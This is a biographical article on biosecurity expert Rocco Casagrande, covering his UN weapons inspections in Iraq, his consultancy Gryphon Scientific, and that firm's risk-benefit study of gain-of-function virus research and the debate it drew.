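# Rocco Casagrande's career: UN weapons inspector, founder of Gryphon Scientific, managing director at Deloitte

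## How did Casagrande train, and what did the inspection work in Iraq involve?

Rocco Casagrande is an American biologist who works on the risks of biological weapons and dangerous laboratory research. In 2002 and 2003 he inspected suspected weapons sites in Iraq, including factories and laboratories, for the United Nations. He later helped found the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which carried out a large study of risky virus research for the US government. In 2023 he began looking for the misuse of biology in the answers of AI models. He became a managing director at Deloitte after it bought Gryphon's business in 2024.

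Biosafety means preventing accidental infections and releases in laboratories, while biosecurity means preventing the theft, deliberate release or other intentional misuse of biological materials and knowledge. The two overlap in practice. At Brookings' *Building Resilience* (2025), a public event in Washington, Casagrande pointed out that vetting laboratory staff helps with both, since the same checks can show who is careless with safety rules and who might steal dangerous material. Something is called dual-use if it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, as a fermenter can serve a brewery or a weapons programme.

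### Training and first jobs

Casagrande earned a bachelor's degree in chemistry and biology at Cornell University and a doctorate in biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to VideoLectures' speaker biography, *Rocco Casagrande*. In his doctoral thesis, *Protein degradation from the endoplasmic reticulum in yeast* (2001), he traced how yeast cells recognize and destroy misfolded proteins. He found that disrupting a stress signal known as the unfolded protein response impairs this process.

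While still a student, Casagrande joined a colloquium on chemical and biological weapons at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government alongside his laboratory work, and he published on the subject before he had his doctorate. Casagrande (2000), in *Biological Terrorism Targeted at Agriculture*, argued that officials should treat an attack on crops or livestock as both grave and likely, whereas policymakers of the time regarded mass-casualty biological terrorism as disastrous but improbable. An agricultural attack would do economic damage, so it could appeal to people who did not want to kill thousands. He thought the government was neglecting the problem. Congress had appropriated $10 billion to counter terrorism the year before, including $1 billion to counter weapons of mass destruction. When the Department of Agriculture then asked for $15.9 million for two counter-terrorism proposals, the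 House approved $2.9 million and the Senate $3.6 million. US law also counted a biological weapon as a weapon of mass destruction only if it killed people.

This was a viewpoint article, and its use of "likely" was based on reasoning about what an adversary could do and might want to do. Casagrande went on to reason in much the same way about Iraq, where evidence later became available.

After MIT, Casagrande went to Surface Logix, a biotechnology firm in the Boston area, where he led a team of biologists and engineers working on real-time detectors for biological agents. He explained to general readers why such detectors are hard to build in Scientific American's *Technology against Terror* (2002). Machines that count airborne particles react quickly, but they cannot distinguish germs from smoke or dust. Machines that read DNA can, but in 2002 they needed around half an hour, which is too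 long to warn people to leave a building, and they missed toxins because toxins contain no DNA.

The Surface Logix detector, a joint project with Radiation Monitoring Devices of Watertown, Massachusetts, relied on antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise invaders. The machine mixed particles from the air with a solution of microscopic magnetic beads, each carrying fluorescent antibodies that stick to one particular microbe. The mixture flowed down a channel about as wide as a human hair, alongside a stream of clean liquid. Just before the channel forked, a magnet pulled the beads and anything stuck to them into the clean stream, and a sensor further along detected the captured microbes by their glow. Smoke and harmless bacteria stayed in the dirty stream, so the device could take in air samples without interruption. Casagrande wrote in the same article that no detector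 then available could both monitor the air continuously and tell harmful organisms from benign ones.

*Device for magnetic immobilization of cells* (Casagrande, Kim and colleagues, 2007), one of his patents, also uses magnetic material, in this case to hold cells in place on a surface. Trea's patent listing, *Rocco Casagrande*, includes two more patents in his name granted to Surface Logix, both for devices that isolate and screen cells. All three were granted in 2007, years after he had left the company.

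By October 2002 Casagrande had also advised the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and was on the roster of inspectors for UNMOVIC, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission. Its inspectors had yet to enter Iraq.

### Why the inspectors went back

After losing the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq promised to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and an earlier UN body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), spent the next seven years checking. Its main clue to a biological weapons program was that Iraq had far more growth medium, a nutrient mixture for bacteria, than Iraqi officials could explain. The officials said some 20 tons had gone into diagnostic tests. A former inspector said in The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* that no hospital or diagnostic institute anywhere could use that much in a lifetime. In July 1995, desperate to have sanctions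 lifted, Iraq admitted that it had used the material to produce anthrax and botulinum toxin.

The inspectors checked Iraq's new figures with a mass balance, which compares the amount of product the raw materials should have yielded with the amount declared. The two amounts still did not match, and UNSCOM estimated that Iraq could have made several times more toxin than it had admitted.

Inspections stopped in 1998 with that question unresolved and resumed in November 2002, under a new UN resolution and the threat of an American attack. According to *Iraq*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, the inspectors seemed to benefit from stronger powers and newer technology. Most observers, according to the briefing, thought Iraqi compliance was superficial, with officials helping the process run smoothly but revealing little of substance. Many people also alleged that Iraq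 had used the four-year gap to hide weapons work in dual-use plants, and the biological teams had to find out whether this was true.

### Inside an inspection

Casagrande headed UNMOVIC's Biological Analysis Lab from December 2002 to March 2003. By his own biography, he took part in more than 50 inspections, or roughly one every other day. The international biological team was small, with just over 30 people, according to a profile of its Dutch leader in UKrant, the University of Groningen's newspaper.

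Much of the work took the inspectors to ordinary places. Scoop's *UN germ warfare experts probe food-processing facilities in Iraq* gives the UN spokesman's account of one day in February 2003. One team visited a food-processing plant at Baquba, about 50 kilometres from Baghdad, and then the biology department of the local university. Another went to a second food company and a centre for tuberculosis and respiratory disease.

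Casagrande described the routine in a talk at MIT on 14 March 2003, just after his return. MIT News reported the talk in *Proof of Iraqi weapons still elusive, U.N. inspector says*. A typical inspection lasted between one and six hours. Inspectors interviewed the site's supervisors and made a rigorous inventory of its activities, equipment and reagents. Detection ranged from sophisticated analysis of microscopic traces of growth medium to plain police work, such as checking whether the paper shredder was still warm or whether anybody had recently used the autoclaves, the steam chambers that sterilise laboratory equipment. Casagrande wrote up findings himself, and the reports went to the Security Council in New York every day.

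Speed also mattered for political reasons. As the work began, Pearce reported in *HANAA to aid weapons inspectors* (HANAA is a handheld DNA analyser) that the UN scientists hoped a new system for analysing samples on the spot would help them avoid the stalemate that had eventually driven UNSCOM out.

Casagrande used Iraq's breweries to show the audience at MIT why a visit was seldom conclusive. Brewers grow microbes in tanks, and a site could make "both beer and anthrax," as he put it. So the inspectors asked whether the brewery made beer, whether the Iraqis had documented any dual-use equipment, and whether the equipment's arrangement made sense for brewing. These checks tested the Iraqis' account of the site, and a false account had a fair chance of failing at least one of them.

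Casagrande called whether the site had the capacity to take part in a weapons programme the most significant question. An honest brewery can pass every other check and may still have that capacity, because brewing and weapons production can use the same tanks. Inspectors can establish from a careful inventory what a plant is able to do, but not what its owners intend to do or, if they cleaned up well, what they have already done.

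### What Casagrande concluded, and what turned out to be true

In the MIT talk, less than a week before the US-led invasion, Casagrande said that access had changed completely. Iraq had been "the land of a million locks" in 1995, but in 2002 the inspectors got in at once. He did not accept that better access meant Iraq had disarmed. Several tons of growth media were still missing, and the quantities of biological agent Iraq had declared did not match what its plants could have produced.

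Casagrande wanted "a robust paper trail" before he would believe that Iraq had destroyed everything, and said that such a decision would be inconsistent with the Iraqis' past behaviour. He compared the inspectors' task to proving that there are no unicorns in California, which is much harder than proving that there are none in a lecture room. He still thought the inspections were worthwhile, although they were slow, because the inspectors' presence held back Iraq's programmes and might deter other governments from starting one.

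Twelve days later, after the war had begun, Casagrande went further on WBUR's *Will Iraq Use WMDs?* (2003), a radio discussion. By then he directed homeland security work at Abt Associates, a large policy research firm. He said Iraq was quite likely to use chemical and biological weapons against American troops, so he was assuming that it had weapons ready to fire. At MIT he had said only that he could not take it on trust that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

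No such attack came. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had essentially lost its weapons of mass destruction capability in 1991, though Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild it once sanctions ended. The group found no stockpile of biological agent and no indication that anybody had researched agents for weapons after 1991. Al Hakam, the main biological plant, operated until 1996, when Iraq destroyed it under UNSCOM's supervision.

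The Survey Group did find that Iraq had kept the expertise and equipment for weapons research. Iraqi scientists had worked on making their own growth media to get round sanctions, although the group had no direct evidence that anybody used the product to grow anthrax after 1991. The Iraqi intelligence service ran up to five laboratories around Baghdad until the invasion. The searchers also identified a clandestine laboratory inside the city's central public health laboratory. Somebody had emptied it of all equipment and documents in December 2002, the month Casagrande's posting began.

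In March 2003, the inspectors knew that the Iraqis were letting them in, that tons of growth media were missing from the accounts, and that the declared production looked too small for the plants. Later findings overturned none of this. But the inference that weapons explained the discrepancies was wrong, and it had relied heavily on Iraq's record of concealment.

The inference was also very common. The Carnegie Endowment's 2004 review, *WMD in Iraq*, quotes the 1999 consensus of US intelligence agencies, which had no direct evidence that Iraq had restarted its programmes but thought it likely given its past behaviour. Casagrande made almost the same argument. Even with hindsight, the Carnegie reviewers thought it had been justifiable to suspect that Iraq held enough growth media for tons of new agent, though they placed the real danger in what Iraq might have done later. Hans Blix, who ran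 UNMOVIC, was more agnostic. He said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* in June 2003 that the failure to find weapons did not surprise him, and that finding them would not have surprised him either.

Blix's position looks like the better one given the evidence available at the time. A government's record of lying is decent evidence that it will lie again, but much weaker evidence of what it is hiding. Missing growth medium might mean a hidden stock, but it might equally mean bad bookkeeping or unrecorded disposal, and nobody could tell which from the ledger. A former deputy for analysis on the UN's nuclear inspection team made a harsher complaint in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, writing that Washington and London had ignored plenty of information from inspectors inside the country. His point applies only partly to biology, because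 nuclear inspectors had no brewery problem of quite this kind. Still, it is fair to say that Casagrande and his colleagues' observations on site have held up better than his conclusions from Iraq's past.

### The tools Casagrande would have wanted

Casagrande talked about Iraq again at the Brookings event in April 2025, when the moderator asked how AI might help biosecurity. He said he would have given his "eye teeth" for today's satellite imagery. The company Planet's small satellites pass over every stretch of land several times a day, with AI to analyse the pictures. Iraq is about the size of California, and he would have liked to know where people had started digging in the past few weeks or months.

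He also wished for AI systems to search trade records, because much of what the inspectors knew about Iraq's weapons programme had come from mismatches in that data, as with the growth media. AI could search far more records, for many more facilities than the UN could cover at the time, and direct inspectors to the right facilities.

Both tools would help inspectors choose where to go, which matters a great deal for a team of thirty in a country the size of Iraq, but they would help less once the team had arrived. Satellite images can show a new excavation, but not a small laboratory inside a public health building or what a brewer intends to do with the tanks. Trade data might have helped more. A fuller search could have traced some of the missing growth media to an innocent use, or it could have turned up more discrepancies like those that so many people misread in 2003.

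## What was Gryphon Scientific, and how did it grow?

After returning from Iraq, Casagrande led the homeland security practice at Abt Associates, his last job before Gryphon Scientific. Like Abt, Gryphon did policy research, but on a much smaller scale and centred on biology. The two firms later worked together on a survey of American laboratories.

### The firm and its clients

Gryphon opened in 2005 and was based in Takoma Park, Maryland, on the edge of Washington. Some profiles call Casagrande its founder. His VideoLectures biography calls him "a founder", which implies at least one partner, and Deloitte's account of the firm's history names no founders. The firm describes itself as a woman-owned small business in *Gryphon Scientific, LLC*, its entry in the contractor directory GovCon in Box. Under federal rules, women must own at least 51 percent of such a business, so Casagrande was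 probably not the majority owner when the firm wrote that. The directory is a weak source, though, and also lists film production among the firm's lines of work.

Gryphon Scientific sold analysis, mostly to the federal government. On its careers page, the company told applicants that it relied mainly on published literature, interviews and its staff's experience in laboratories, policy offices and the field. It also advised governments in developing countries on public health.

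Public figures on the firm's growth are patchy. According to Inknowvation's *Company Profile*, Gryphon won its first federal small-business research award in 2011 and its latest in 2022. An undated jobs listing, Built In's *Gryphon Scientific*, lists 62 employees. The best income figure is from Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm*, which reports about $5.5 million in unclassified prime contract obligations in the 12 months before the firm's sale in 2024, nearly all from the departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Defense.

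If Gryphon still had about 62 employees by then, that comes to less than $90,000 per employee before rent and overheads, so the firm very likely had other income. The figure excludes classified work, private clients and subcontracts, and Gryphon had at least some private clients and subcontracts.

Casagrande was managing director for most of this time. According to the committee biographies for the National Academies' *Cutting Edge Scientific Capabilities for Biological Detection*, he led dozens of federal projects as principal investigator. One was the study behind the government's guidance asking DNA synthesis companies to screen customers' orders. Another assessed what safety measures the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a federal laboratory for livestock diseases, would need. He had been warning about attacks on livestock since 2000. The best-known project was the study of gain-of-function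 research, experiments expected to make a virus more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter.

By April 2023, when he testified to a House committee, Casagrande was chair of Gryphon's board, a role also called executive chairman. The National Academies biography lists him as managing director some 20 years after his doctorate, so he changed roles in about 2021 or later.

### What the consulting consisted of

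The COVID-19 pandemic brought Gryphon a good deal of work. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health needed to know what the fast-growing research meant for workers. Between June 2020 and October 2021, according to Deloitte, Gryphon's staff screened nearly 200,000 titles and condensed the useful publications into more than 2,600 summaries. The work led to journal articles on how the virus spread in workplaces and on pandemic-related workplace violence. For the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which Casagrande had advised before he went to Iraq, the team built a tool to predict how an outbreak would spread between countries. Deloitte lists Casagrande among nine staff on the COVID-19 projects.

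He is not on the list for the laboratory survey, on which Abt was a partner. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wanted to know whether clinical laboratories, which normally test patients' samples, could and would take on extra testing in an emergency. Gryphon surveyed them between January and September 2021 and got what Deloitte describes as the first nationally representative picture of the sector. In late 2022 the team took the results to laboratory and public health officials and worked out options for closer partnerships.

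Deloitte published these descriptions to advertise a business it had just bought. They are good evidence of what Gryphon's staff produced and for whom, but they don't measure whether workplaces became safer or testing faster.

### How fast does biotechnology spread?

The firm's research included *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (Jackson, Sumner and colleagues, 2019), a study in *Nature Biotechnology* of how long a new technique takes to spread from a few well-funded specialists to people with little training or money. Casagrande designed the analysis with Shawn Jackson and Louise Sumner, who wrote the manuscript with his input. The Department of Homeland Security funded the work through a contract held by the Battelle Memorial Institute, a large research contractor.

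The team took 22 techniques that biologists now use widely, the oldest from 1937 and the newest, CRISPR gene editing, from 2012. For each, they searched public sources to find when another laboratory first repeated the work, a company first sold a kit, someone first offered the technique as a paid service, and a university first taught it in a practical class. At each of these milestones, they also rated the skill and money a user would need, on a four-step scale from very high to low. Low skill meant no training beyond secondary school biology, and low cost meant roughly that a user did not need a proper facility.

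They then plotted the number of years each technique had taken against the year it was invented, and fitted exponential curves. In these curves, the waiting time shrinks by a constant percentage for each later year of invention, about 2.6 percent for low skill. They extended the curves to make the forecasts. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, and a value of 1 is a perfect fit.

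| Milestone | Techniques with a date | Median wait so far (years) | R² | Forecast for 2020 (years) | Forecast for 2030 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 17 | 13 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Low cost | 14 | 12 | 0.53 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| University practical class | 21 | 12 | 0.68 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Paid service | 19 | 16 | 0.81 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The headline figures are therefore under four and a half years for a technique invented in 2020 and under three and a half for one invented in 2030. Jackson and colleagues emphasized paid services because a person who can buy a result doesn't have to learn how to produce it.

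The direction of the trend is believable. Mammalian cell culture, introduced in 1948, took 40 years to reach the low-skill rating, while the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA, introduced in 1985, took six. Other researchers have found that technologies from steam engines to the internet spread faster the later they were invented.

The forecasts deserve much less trust. A study published in 2019 could include a technique from 2012 only if it had spread quickly. Two gene-editing methods that came shortly before CRISPR have no low-skill date, so the low-skill curve omits them, and CRISPR, at four years, is the only invention from after 2000 left in it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged the bias and judged it minor because the trend holds across the whole period. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it does little to support a forecast that depends on the newest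 part of the curve. They also argued that gaps in the evidence would make their dates too late, so the true pace would be even faster. The two errors would skew the estimated pace in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

The "low skill" measure also has a problem. Jackson and colleagues counted use in a school or university laboratory as evidence that people with few resources could use a technique. In 11 of the 17 cases with a low-skill date, the waiting time is the same as for the first university class. But a student in a practical class has an instructor, working equipment and a tested exercise, all of which a person working alone lacks. The low-skill forecast is therefore closer to an estimate of when a technique can be taught than of when an amateur could manage it unaided.

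Koen Beumer, who studies innovation at Utrecht University, objected to the word "democratization" in *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability* (2021). He wrote that social scientists use it to mean giving the public a say in which technologies get developed and how, and that treating wide access as democratic assumes the technology is a good thing. Jackson and colleagues replied that they had meant only the dictionary sense, making something available to all. Beumer accepted that their timeframes were valuable.

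### Mapping policy and China's industry

In 2018 Gryphon published a map of American policy against biological threats. The summary in Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, an archive on a biodefense news site, divides the field into biosecurity and biodefense, the ability to detect an attack or outbreak, respond to it and trace its source. Gryphon's analysts worked out how the policies in force in 2017 depended on and affected one another, which Pandora Report describes as the first analysis of the whole field as a system. They added historical case studies of opportunity costs, the benefits a country gives up when it adopts a policy. The resulting roadmap for carrying out the policies included one framework for judging whether agencies had implemented a policy and another for estimating its opportunity costs. Pandora Report credits only the firm, so there is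 no good reason to attribute the map to Casagrande himself.

Casagrande's colleague Mark Kazmierczak, a molecular biologist who had joined Gryphon in 2010, wrote the 2019 report on China's biotechnology industry, according to his biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Mark Kazmierczak, PhD*. Gryphon worked with Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China's economy, to examine how far American companies had helped the industry grow and what that meant for American prosperity and security. According to Pandora Report, they found that Chinese government support and growing contact with foreign countries had driven the expansion, and they recommended steps to protect the American industry.

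### The proposal for a national agency

Several of Gryphon's later projects dealt with gaps in laboratory oversight. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid the firm to find out how much American research on human pathogens takes place in private companies and non-profits, which face less federal scrutiny than universities and government laboratories. Casagrande, Daniel Greene and others combined several sources of data and estimated that these companies and non-profits do about a quarter of the research.

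In a 2022 paper with Ritterson as lead author, Gryphon staff proposed a national agency for biorisk management, which covers biosafety and biosecurity. They argued that a patchwork of federal, state and local rules left major gaps, and that one agency could coordinate those rules. A companion paper, with Dettmann as lead author, set out 19 ideas for improving biorisk management that the team had gathered in conversations with specialists.

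Casagrande took the agency proposal to Congress. He submitted the paper with his House testimony and credited it to Ritterson and colleagues. Casagrande (2023), in *Testimony Before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce*, told members that a privately funded group could do risky work on some influenza strains in a makeshift laboratory, and no federal body would have the power to check its safety or stop it. He wanted one agency to be responsible for all dangerous pathogens, whoever paid for the research, but he did not mind whether Congress created a new agency or gave the job to an existing one.

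He answered the objection that more oversight would stifle research by saying that Canada, Switzerland, Germany and Britain already had comprehensive systems and equally strong research. Canada and Switzerland also had more laboratories per head able to handle the most dangerous pathogens. This is decent evidence that a country can have both strict oversight and strong research, but weaker evidence about how hard the change would be for the United States, which would have to take powers away from several agencies.

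Others soon made similar proposals in more detail. In *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*, Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024) proposed moving powers from the CDC, the Department of Agriculture and other bodies into a single regulator, independent of any agency that funds research. Congress would have to pass a new law for the regulator to cover private laboratories as well, as they proposed. The following January, Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put forward a version from Texas A&M University in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*. The authority would itself review any research that could cause a pandemic before the work began, according to the Bush School's summary of their recommendations, *An Independent Bioresponsibility Agency for Safe and Secure Life Sciences Research*. Gerald Epstein moderated Casagrande's panel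 at the Brookings event in Washington that April.

Gillum and colleagues cite the Gryphon paper among earlier calls for a single agency, along with a 2023 piece that Koblentz wrote with Casagrande. They knew the firm's work but may not have gotten the idea from it, since people who study American biosafety keep finding the same gaps, and the field is small enough that they read and write with one another. *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* (Franz, January 2026) endorsed Gillum's call for reform but warned that the politicization of biosecurity could undermine a new system before it was established.

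### Six questions about benefits

Regulators who review risky research also have to judge its benefits. Greene and Casagrande (2022) tried to make that easier in *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research*. Reviewers usually rely on expert opinion about a project's value to public health, but experts are poor at predicting where research will lead. In the dispute over gain-of-function research, experts had disagreed about its value for developing drugs and vaccines, and there was no obvious way to settle the question.

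Greene and Casagrande avoided this problem by assuming that the research would succeed completely and protect every person and domestic animal from the disease. The benefit could then be no greater than the harm the disease would otherwise do. If a project's risks outweigh even that benefit, there is no need to predict how well the research would work.

The framework turns this into a flowchart of six yes-or-no questions. Some concern whether the pathogen is circulating in people or domestic animals, has done so before, or soon will. Others cover the same points for the variants under study, because work on a variant unlikely to arise naturally has a less certain benefit. A project can also earn credit if it would help develop a countermeasure, including one against a different disease. The answers place the project on a five-point scale from "extremely uncertain" to "more certain" benefits.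 A reviewer without specialist knowledge could answer the questions from a grant proposal, before any experiments began.

The framework scores every project as if it will succeed, so a brilliant project and a pointless one on the same circulating virus would get the same score. The scale also grades how certain a benefit is, not how many lives are at stake, so its scores cannot be compared directly with an estimate of expected deaths from an accident. Greene and Casagrande accepted that the score alone was not enough for a decision and wanted reviewers to assess scientific merit, biosafety risk and biosecurity risk separately. Used that way, the test could expose a weak claim about public health, but it could not show that a project was worth its risks. Pandora Report lists the paper as part of an unfinished project that needed more money before the team could circulate the framework among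 experts.

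## What did Gryphon's government study of risky virus research find?

Gryphon's best-known study grew out of a dispute over flu research. In 2012 two groups of scientists published experiments in which they had altered a dangerous bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while opponents feared it could start one. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended some of the experiments that year. The dispute resumed in the summer of 2014 after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, although none involved gain-of-function research.

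That October the White House paused new federal funding for projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. The government also asked researchers with other funding to stop such work voluntarily. *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) describes these terms. It is a draft from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the federal panel assigned to work out how officials should judge such projects in future.

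The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired Gryphon to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research and inform the panel. NIH funded such research, so it made sense to use an outside contractor. Casagrande was the principal investigator. The study took eight months, and the draft released in December 2015 was about a thousand pages long.

In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, slides for the panel, Casagrande (2016) divided the work into three parts. One gave numerical estimates of the risk of accidents. Another, which was only partly quantitative, covered deliberate acts against a laboratory and the misuse of published findings. The last covered the benefits and whether safer methods could provide them. Throughout, the team focused on how much more risk a modified virus poses than the natural one.

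### How the accident model worked

Gryphon's team calculated the risk of an accident as a product:

*risk = chance of an infection outside containment × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × consequences of a global outbreak*

Because the terms multiply, moderate increases can combine into a large one. In a second talk with the same title, at the National Academies that March, Casagrande (2016) gave the example of a modification that makes escape two to three times as likely and raises deaths about tenfold, which increases the risk 20- to 30-fold.

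For the first term, the team used fault trees, which start from a bad result, such as an infected worker, and work backward through everything that has to go wrong to produce it. For example, someone might spill a sample while wearing a badly fitted respirator. The analysts give each failure a probability, multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together, and add up the separate routes to the same result.

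For the second term, the analysts used a branching model, which follows an outbreak from person to person. Each infected person infects a random number of others, sometimes nobody, so many outbreaks die out by chance even when the virus is contagious. By running the model many times, the analysts can count how often an outbreak outgrows local efforts to stop it. For the third term, they used models of how epidemics spread through whole populations.

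Few of the inputs were known exactly, so the team gave them ranges. A Monte Carlo simulation picked a value at random from each range, calculated the result and repeated this many times. The published ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these results.

The model predicts about one laboratory infection in work with pandemic influenza for every ten in comparable work with seasonal influenza. The study's table of laboratory infections gives the ratio as 0.10, with a range of 0.07 to 0.15. The comparison assumes that seasonal influenza is handled at biosafety level 2, an ordinary containment laboratory, and pandemic influenza at level 3, where the precautions are stricter.

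That figure covers only the likelihood of infection. An infection with a pandemic strain may do far more damage, so the laboratory with fewer infections can still be the more dangerous one. The range is probably also too narrow, because a simulation reflects only the uncertainty that analysts put into it and leaves out any route to infection missing from their tree.

The government wanted an absolute figure, such as infections per year. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that Gryphon could not give a sound one because hardly anyone had measured how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories. The team found one source of such measurements, on animal bites, and took most of its error rates from the nuclear and aerospace industries.

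A ratio is less sensitive to this problem. If laboratory workers make twice as many mistakes as the borrowed rates imply, the predicted infections roughly double in both laboratories and the ratio stays near 0.10. The errors don't cancel completely, because some mistakes, such as wearing a respirator incorrectly, matter more in a laboratory that relies on respirators.

### What the team concluded

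Most accidents would not spread infection beyond the laboratory. In its draft, Gryphon estimated that a worker infected with seasonal flu had about a 2 percent chance of starting a local outbreak, and that such an outbreak had about a 20 percent chance of becoming a pandemic. Together, these give a 0.4 percent chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic. The figures come from *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015), the most detailed public critique of the accident model.

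Most modifications changed the risk little. According to NSABB, only some raised it five- to tenfold or more, and a twofold change was probably within the uncertainty of the data. The greatest concern was a combination of traits, because a flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and also killed a large enough share of patients would pose more risk of a global pandemic than any known natural strain.

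The benefits were also uneven. Gain-of-function methods were clearly hard to replace in producing seasonal flu vaccine and developing animal models of coronavirus disease. The panel noted that Gryphon had identified few benefits for pandemic influenza that other methods could not provide.

The security findings were more surprising, because the debate had mostly been about accidents. Gryphon judged that the most likely threat was an insider, or an outsider working with one. Laboratories monitor their workers' health and can isolate anyone who may have been exposed, but nobody is monitoring a member of the public who is secretly infected, so an outbreak is much more likely to follow. According to Casagrande's slides, one such deliberate act every 50 to 200 years would match the whole risk from accidents. Given how often people had stolen or misused laboratory materials, the team thought biosecurity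 deserved as much attention as biosafety.

The 50-to-200-year figure is a threshold and doesn't predict how often such attacks will occur. NSABB pointed out that Gryphon's calculation begins with one or ten people already infected, because the likelihood of those first infections can't be estimated. It also depends on the historical rate of laboratory infections, one of the weakest numbers in the study. Equal attention is still a sensible conclusion, because the threshold is so low that nobody could safely assume the real rate is below it.

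### Klotz's estimate of deaths

Lynn Klotz, a senior science fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wanted an estimate of the absolute risk, which Gryphon had been reluctant to emphasise. Gryphon's draft included a rough one. The team knew of no infections in about 100 mostly seasonal flu laboratories over 20 years, but assumed that three might have gone unreported. From this, it estimated that the laboratories together could trigger a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

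Klotz called this basically a guess. He complained that much of the chapter's data had no references, and that the team had ignored accident records compiled by the CDC. He also thought that quoting risks as one event in so many years made them sound smaller than they were. He accepted Gryphon's numbers for the sake of argument and calculated the expected deaths from one laboratory studying airborne bird flu for one year.

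| Step | Figure | Where Klotz got it |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory per year, seasonal flu | 0.0015 | Gryphon's three supposed infections in 2,000 laboratory-years |
| Adjustment for stricter containment | × 0.03 | Gryphon's value for SARS laboratories |
| Chance that an infection leads to a pandemic | × 0.004 | Gryphon's model for seasonal flu |
| Deaths in the pandemic | × about 90 million | Klotz's assumption that a quarter of humanity is infected and 5 percent of those die |
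| Expected deaths per laboratory per year | 16.4 | Product of the above |

He wrote that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with 16.4 expected deaths a year. He wanted a ban on making and studying such viruses.

The arithmetic is right, and the basic point is strong, since even a tiny chance of 90 million deaths may be too much to accept. But the 16.4 figure deserves little confidence. Gryphon considered anything from zero to ten unreported infections, and that range alone would move the result from zero to about 55. The figure is also an average, and the actual risk is one pandemic in about 5.6 million laboratory-years, with no deaths in the others.

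Klotz suspected that the true figure was 50 times higher, because an infected researcher could seed a pandemic directly and Gryphon had added an unnecessary intermediate step. That correction looks too big because it treats the researcher like any other infected person in the community. The 2 percent in Gryphon's model presumably reflects the monitoring and isolation of laboratory workers, though it is unclear how well those measures work in practice.

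### Objections from both sides

Casagrande presented the results to the panel on 7 January 2016. In its minutes, NSABB (2016) recorded objections from people who wanted less of this research and from people who did it.

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, said that Gryphon's probabilities of infection and escape were inexplicably low, but that even these produced risks too high to justify the most worrying experiments. He and Tom Inglesby, of a health security centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, thought the benefits were overstated because the claims came largely from scientists already doing the work. David Relman of Stanford objected to the assumption that laboratories elsewhere were as safe as American ones. He also disputed Gryphon's view that further flu research would reveal little of use to an attacker because so much was already published. He said that nobody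 can know every attacker's motives and that people can combine new information with old.

Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the two bird flu experiments, complained of the opposite bias. He said that Gryphon had left out the extra precautions in laboratories like his in Rotterdam, and that the absolute risk was hypothetical because nobody had recorded an infection with the relevant viruses. Kanta Subbarao, a flu researcher at NIH, said the team had understated the risk of not doing the research.

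Both sides criticized the study, and some of their objections were better than others. The complaint about the benefits was fair. Gryphon's Corey Meyer told the meeting that all the researchers they interviewed used both gain-of-function and alternative methods. The team had approached people who used only the alternatives but got little response. Casagrande said they had tried to interview both sides, and according to his slides, they had also checked every published argument. These steps reduce the problem, but scientists who do an experiment still know more about its uses than about how well others could manage without it.

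The most consequential objection was to the baseline in Gryphon's summaries, which compared modified pandemic flu viruses with the natural virus of 1918. That virus killed tens of millions of people, so almost nothing looks much worse. Inglesby said it should not set the threshold of acceptable risk, and NSABB agreed that such a high baseline could hide significant increases in risk.

Casagrande replied that readers of the full report could choose any strain for comparison. At the National Academies in March, he said the team had chosen the 1918 virus because hardly anybody was proposing to stop research on the natural virus, so it seemed a reasonable marker for the most risk society would allow. The criticism improved the revised report, which used more comparison strains. The revision also accounted for immunity people had acquired from recent flu, and some modifications of pandemic strains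 that had seemed to add little risk in the draft now added more.

Casagrande also conceded that the absolute estimates were the weakest part of the assessment and said that nobody should base policy on them. He wanted officials to decide how much risk was acceptable at each level of containment for any virus, modified or not. Without such a benchmark, he argued, even a hundredfold increase in risk is hard to interpret, because the starting risk may be almost zero. He questioned suspending work on a modified virus when a nearby laboratory may study a more dangerous natural one. The objection is reasonable, though it could equally support tighter rules for the natural virus.

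### What the government did with it

The panel's working group called the study comprehensive, objective and reasonable, but regretted that Gryphon had not put risks and benefits in comparable terms. The full panel unanimously approved its recommendations on 24 May 2016, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016).

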